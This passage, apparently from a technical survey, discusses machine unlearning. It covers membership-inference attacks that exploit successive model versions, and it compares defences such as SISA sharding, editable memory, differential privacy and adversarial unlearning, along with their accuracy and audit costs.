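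However, successive public versions of a model often differ by much more than a few deletions. New data, different training settings or a new architecture could hide the effect of deleting Anna's photograph. The experiments above mostly compare models that differ only by a deletion, so they probably overstate what an attacker could learn from two ordinary releases.

An attacker may have more than two versions of the model. Fu and colleagues trained an attack on a sample's confidence scores across a series of updates to infer when the sample entered and left the training data. If a service trains on its users' queries, these dates could reveal roughly when someone was ill. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a separate privacy guarantee for each release does not by itself limit what the whole series reveals.

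*Forget Unlearning* (2022) objects that these attacks fall outside the right to be forgotten because they rely on information published before the request. No unlearning method can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but the developer publishes the second version after the request. In the decision tree experiments, an attacker could learn almost nothing from the original model until they could compare it with the new one. People who request deletion to protect their privacy have good reason to care about this leak, whether or not the law covers it.

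Tests of the unlearned model alone can't detect this leak. The formal definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so retraining meets it exactly, with $\varepsilon = 0$. An evaluator who saw only the retrained Phi-1.5 would find that it reproduced 0.4% of the deleted texts, but an attacker who also had the original model could extract 22.4%.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations include earlier versions of the model. Retraining then becomes one of the methods under test instead of the standard for the others. The evaluator also has to run the best available attack on the original model alone, since only the improvement over that result comes from publishing a second version. Comparing the original with another model trained on all the same data would show how much of the improvement comes from the randomness of training.

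## What reduces the trace, and at what cost?

Retraining without the deleted samples leaves none of their influence in the new model, but someone who kept the original can still compare the two versions. Developers who can't retrain for every request can use methods that need less compute, though most of these offer weaker guarantees.

| Option | What it guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the affected shards | No influence from deleted samples | Lower accuracy on hard tasks, little saving after many deletions |
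| Keep sample-specific information in a removable memory | Nothing formal | Special design from the start, extra storage, slower predictions |
| Train with differential privacy | A limit on what any attack can learn about one sample | A large loss of accuracy |
| Approximate unlearning | Nothing formal | Some accuracy, expensive testing |

### Retraining only part of the model

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed the sharded training described earlier, which they call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer also divides each shard into slices. Each shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each new slice. If Anna's photograph is in the eighth of ten slices, retraining can start from the weights saved after the seventh.

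With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, one deletion is at best $S(R+1)/2$ times faster than full retraining. That is 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices, if the deleted sample happens to be in the last slice. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If $K$ deletions fall on the shards at random and the developer handles them together, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}.$$

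With 20 shards, one random deletion requires retraining 5% of the shards, eight require 34% on average, and 60 require 95%. This is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only below about three requests per shard. Slicing still helps beyond that point, but it takes extra storage.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than retraining, and 18 deletions from SVHN 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each class. Starting from a pre-trained network reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA can't then delete anything the network learned in pre-training.

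A developer who can predict which users are likely to request deletion can store their data together, so that fewer models need retraining.

SISA guarantees that the new model never trained on the deleted photograph. To verify this, an auditor only has to check that the developer followed the procedure, and doesn't need to show that attacks fail. But the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with the old model, as the TC-UMIA experiments showed.

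### A memory that the developer can edit

Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, tried to avoid retraining altogether. Their model, MUNKEY, is a vision transformer with an external memory that stores a key and a token for each training picture. The key is a list of features from a separate, frozen encoder, and the token is a list of numbers learned during training. The token is meant to hold whatever is specific to that picture, while the network's weights learn what pictures have in common.

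During training, the network receives each picture with its token, but sometimes it receives only one of the two, so that it doesn't learn to rely on just one. At other times it receives an average of the tokens of similar pictures, because a new picture will have no token of its own. To classify a new picture, MUNKEY finds the stored keys most like it, runs the network once with each of their tokens, and takes a weighted average of the outputs.

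To delete Anna's photograph, the developer removes its key and token. This takes almost no time, whereas the fastest of the other unlearning methods took 105.8 seconds on CIFAR-10. Each training pass took about 2% longer than with an ordinary transformer.

But the network also trained on Anna's photograph, and its weights don't change. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that their design only encourages the network to store such information in the memory and doesn't formally guarantee it, so they tested it with RMIA, using 64 shadow models. When they removed the memory and attacked the network alone, the AUC was about 0.5, meaning the attack found little trace in the weights.

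After deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, MUNKEY differed from a retrained MUNKEY model on three accuracies and the attack's AUC (as a percentage) by an average of 0.56 points, so none of the four differences exceeded about 2.2 points. The best of the other methods differed from its own retrained reference by an average of 2.71 points. The AUC summarises the attack's performance over all pictures, so a few could still be badly exposed.

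MUNKEY's test accuracy was 92.63%, compared with 78.13% for a retrained ordinary transformer. Most of this advantage probably comes from the frozen encoder, which was pre-trained on other pictures, since a plain nearest-neighbour classifier reached 91.06%. If the encoder's training data included Anna's photograph, deleting her key wouldn't remove the photograph's influence on the encoder. Laguna and colleagues also tested an encoder trained only on separate data, which avoids this problem. But a developer can't add any of this to a model already in use.

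### What differential privacy can promise

Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each sample's influence, protects samples before anyone asks for a deletion. If training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, every attack on a single sample obeys

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta,$$

including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack can have a true positive rate above 7.4% at a 1% false positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 6$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 403, so this inequality sets no useful limit at that false positive rate.

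The original model therefore satisfies the formal definition of unlearning for one sample, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, even if the developer does nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues object that this isn't deletion, because the sample keeps some influence. Removing all of that influence would require $\varepsilon = 0$, and the model then couldn't learn anything from its data.

The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and the developer removes $k$ samples one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ removals can change it by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the maximum factor is about 1.6 for one photograph and 148 for ten.

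Anna's protection is that much weaker if all ten photographs show her, but if they show ten different people, the original limit still applies to each person's photograph. Even then, the unchanged model may differ a lot from one retrained without all ten, so the developer can no longer claim that the two are practically equivalent.

Noise also lowers accuracy, as it did in the defences tested against TC-UMIA. A developer willing to accept that loss might train with differential privacy and then run an approximate unlearning method. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, tested this combination with three unlearning methods, including SalUn, on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To save computation, they trained one shadow model with each picture and one without it, then used 100 shifted, flipped or rotated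 copies to estimate how much the outputs vary. On CIFAR-10 this took 0.53 GPU hours per picture, compared with 4.76 for the full LiRA attack, and achieved almost the same AUC.

After unlearning, all the forgotten pictures were harder to recognise as training data than they had been in the original private model, whereas in ordinary models a small share became easier to recognise. This is a modest standard, since a picture can be harder to recognise than before and still be easier to recognise than it would be after retraining. Some retained pictures were more exposed than the developer's promised privacy limit allowed. This happened to more of them when the pictures most at risk were deleted.

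Gu and colleagues link these breaches to the privacy onion effect, in which removing exposed samples exposes others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the differential privacy guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including what remains after a deletion. A more likely cause is that unlearning methods reuse the retained data without adding the noise the guarantee requires.

The number of breaches is also uncertain. The paper's introduction correctly compares the logarithm of TPR/FPR with $\varepsilon$, but its formal criteria compare the ratio itself with $\varepsilon$. If the experiments used the ratio, a picture would fail at a ratio of 2 instead of 7.4 when $\varepsilon = 2$. The researchers also kept the largest ratio for each picture, estimated from about 250 models with the picture and 250 without, so chance could have produced some of the breaches.

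### Sparsity and training against an attack

Most developers already have an ordinary model and can only use approximate methods. One of these, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, left few of the vulnerable pictures recognisable in the RULI tests, but its results depend heavily on how strongly it pushes weights towards zero. In Laguna and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it lowered the attack's AUC to 0.508 but also lowered test accuracy to 52.8%, about 25 points below retraining. In a CIFAR-100 test from *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, it hardly removed anything, leaving forget-set accuracy at 96.9%, compared with 58.7% after retraining.

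Another approach is to make an attack part of the unlearning process. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, set this up as a game between an unlearner and an auditor. At each step, the auditor trains a simple classifier to separate forgotten pictures from test pictures by the model's outputs. The unlearner then changes the model's weights $\theta_u$ to reduce

$$L(\theta_u) + \alpha\,M(\theta_u, \theta_a),$$

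where $L$ is the loss on the retain set, $M$ measures the attack's success, $\theta_a$ is the auditor's best classifier for the current model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

The difficulty is that changing the model also changes the best attack. Let $z$ be the model's outputs. The best classifier satisfies a set of equations $f(z, \theta_a) = 0$, and differentiating them shows how it responds to a change in the outputs:

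$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dz} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_a}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}.$$

(This is the standard form. The paper inverts the other derivative, apparently by mistake.) The unlearner can then anticipate the auditor's response. The computation grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem, so the attack has to be simple. Di and colleagues used a linear classifier and ruled out neural-network attacks as generally too slow.

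After the model unlearned a tenth of CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 0.513, close to the 0.508 for retraining. Unlearning took a tenth as long as retraining, but test accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 92.9% for retraining. The model was still 4.1 points more accurate on forgotten pictures than on test pictures, so even the gap attack would be right about 52% of the time.

Di and colleagues scored the method with the same kind of population attack they had trained it against, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist a per-sample attack. The unlearner could defeat the auditor by leaving some forgotten pictures' logits too high and others' too low, a pattern that population attacks tend to miss.

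*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends simple attacks on the grounds that they generally rank unlearning methods in the same order as U-LiRA. That argument is reasonable for comparing methods that developers haven't tuned against either attack, but much weaker for a method that directly minimises the simple attack's success. *WARP* (2025) points out that U-LiRA, by contrast, adapts to each method, because its shadow models go through the same unlearning algorithm with the same settings.

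### Do the best methods withstand stronger attacks?

The *Deep Unlearn* benchmark of 18 methods offers some evidence that methods that defeat a simple attack can also resist a stronger one. Cadet and colleagues used five image datasets and two types of network, and tuned each method to match a retrained model's accuracies and to defeat a population attack. They then ran U-LiRA, a stronger attack, on the best performers, using ResNets and CIFAR-10.

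Two methods stood out for resisting both attacks. Masked Small Gradients (MSG) is the weight-resetting competition entry called Kookmin. Convolution Transpose (CT) transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, which scrambles what they have learned, and then trains on the retain set. On average, MSG was 5.3 times faster than retraining and CT 10.6 times faster.

But MSG was much less accurate than retraining on CIFAR-100, labelling only 38% of test pictures correctly, compared with 55% for retraining and 53% for CT. The U-LiRA test covered only CIFAR-10, so it isn't known whether CT would resist the attack on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. Cadet and colleagues warn that the evidence for an approximate method is only as strong as the attacks used to test it.

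*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (July 2026) provides a more recent comparison, although the researchers were testing their own method, GSUO. GSUO gives each forgotten picture its own target. If the original model was confident about a picture, the target is a mixture of the model's old output and equal probabilities for all classes. If the model was unsure, the target is the typical output for the most similar wrong class. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

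On CIFAR-10, GSUO's accuracy was 82.25% on the forget set and 82.08% on the test set. This gap of 0.17 points was smaller than the 0.63 points for retraining, and GSUO took 7 seconds, compared with 230 for retraining. But the U-LiRA attack still had an AUC of 0.749 against GSUO, which was the best result among the methods compared but far from the ideal 0.5.

GSUO's targets may explain why, because moving uncertain pictures towards a wrong class lowers forget-set accuracy by design, much like the invented rule that returned wrong labels for 50 deleted pictures. The targets are also guesses about what a retrained model would do, and a separate target for each picture doesn't help much if it is wrong. Even when Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning each text at its correct level, many of the texts drifted past it. The comparison doesn't include MSG or CT, the two methods that did best in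 *Deep Unlearn*, so it can't show whether GSUO improves on them.

Methods designed for deleting whole classes haven't solved the problem either, since U-LiRA could usually still tell TREW's models from retrained ones.

### When testing costs more than retraining

Gathering evidence that an approximate method works may take far more computation than retraining would. Cadet and colleagues' tuning procedure, for example, compares every setting with a retrained model, even though approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. For the U-LiRA test, they tried 200 settings in each of 32 searches, or 6,400 unlearning runs per method. MSG runs 6.8 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, so its search took about as much computation as 940 retrainings. Producing the 640 unlearned models for the attack itself took about as much as another 94.

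As Triantafillou and colleagues suggest, a developer could spread the cost of one audit over many deletions. Suppose the audit takes as much computation as $A$ retrainings, and each unlearning run takes a fraction $u$ of one. After $k$ deletions, the approximate route has cost $A + ku$ and retraining each time has cost $k$, so the approximate route is cheaper once

$$k > \frac{A}{1-u}.$$

One estimate in the competition paper's main analysis used 1,024 original models, 1,024 retrained models and 1,024 unlearning runs. If each unlearning run takes a fifth of the time of retraining, the audit's compute, $A$, is equivalent to about 2,250 retraining runs, and unlearning saves enough compute to offset it after about 2,800 deletions.

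Here, a deletion means one run of the unlearning method, however many people's requests it covers. If 100 people ask in the same week, a single retraining can remove all their data. The audit is therefore worthwhile mainly for a company that must act on requests too quickly to collect them into batches. SISA doesn't require this audit, but it saves less time as each batch includes more requests.

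Spreading the cost also works only if the audit's result holds for forget sets that the developer didn't test. There is reason to doubt this, because gradient ascent worked on some CIFAR-10 forget sets and failed on others, and only some of the competition entries still beat older methods on a new dataset. The size of the forget set can also matter. In the GSUO experiments, the difference between forget-set and test accuracy was 0.01 points with 15% of the data deleted, 3.78 with 25% and 0.53 with 30%.

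Most audits, including *Deep Unlearn*, test a single deletion from a freshly trained model. A company that relies on one audit for 2,800 deletions would have to either run unlearning repeatedly on the same model or return to the original model each time with a larger forget set. Either way, most of its deletions would happen under conditions the audit didn't test.
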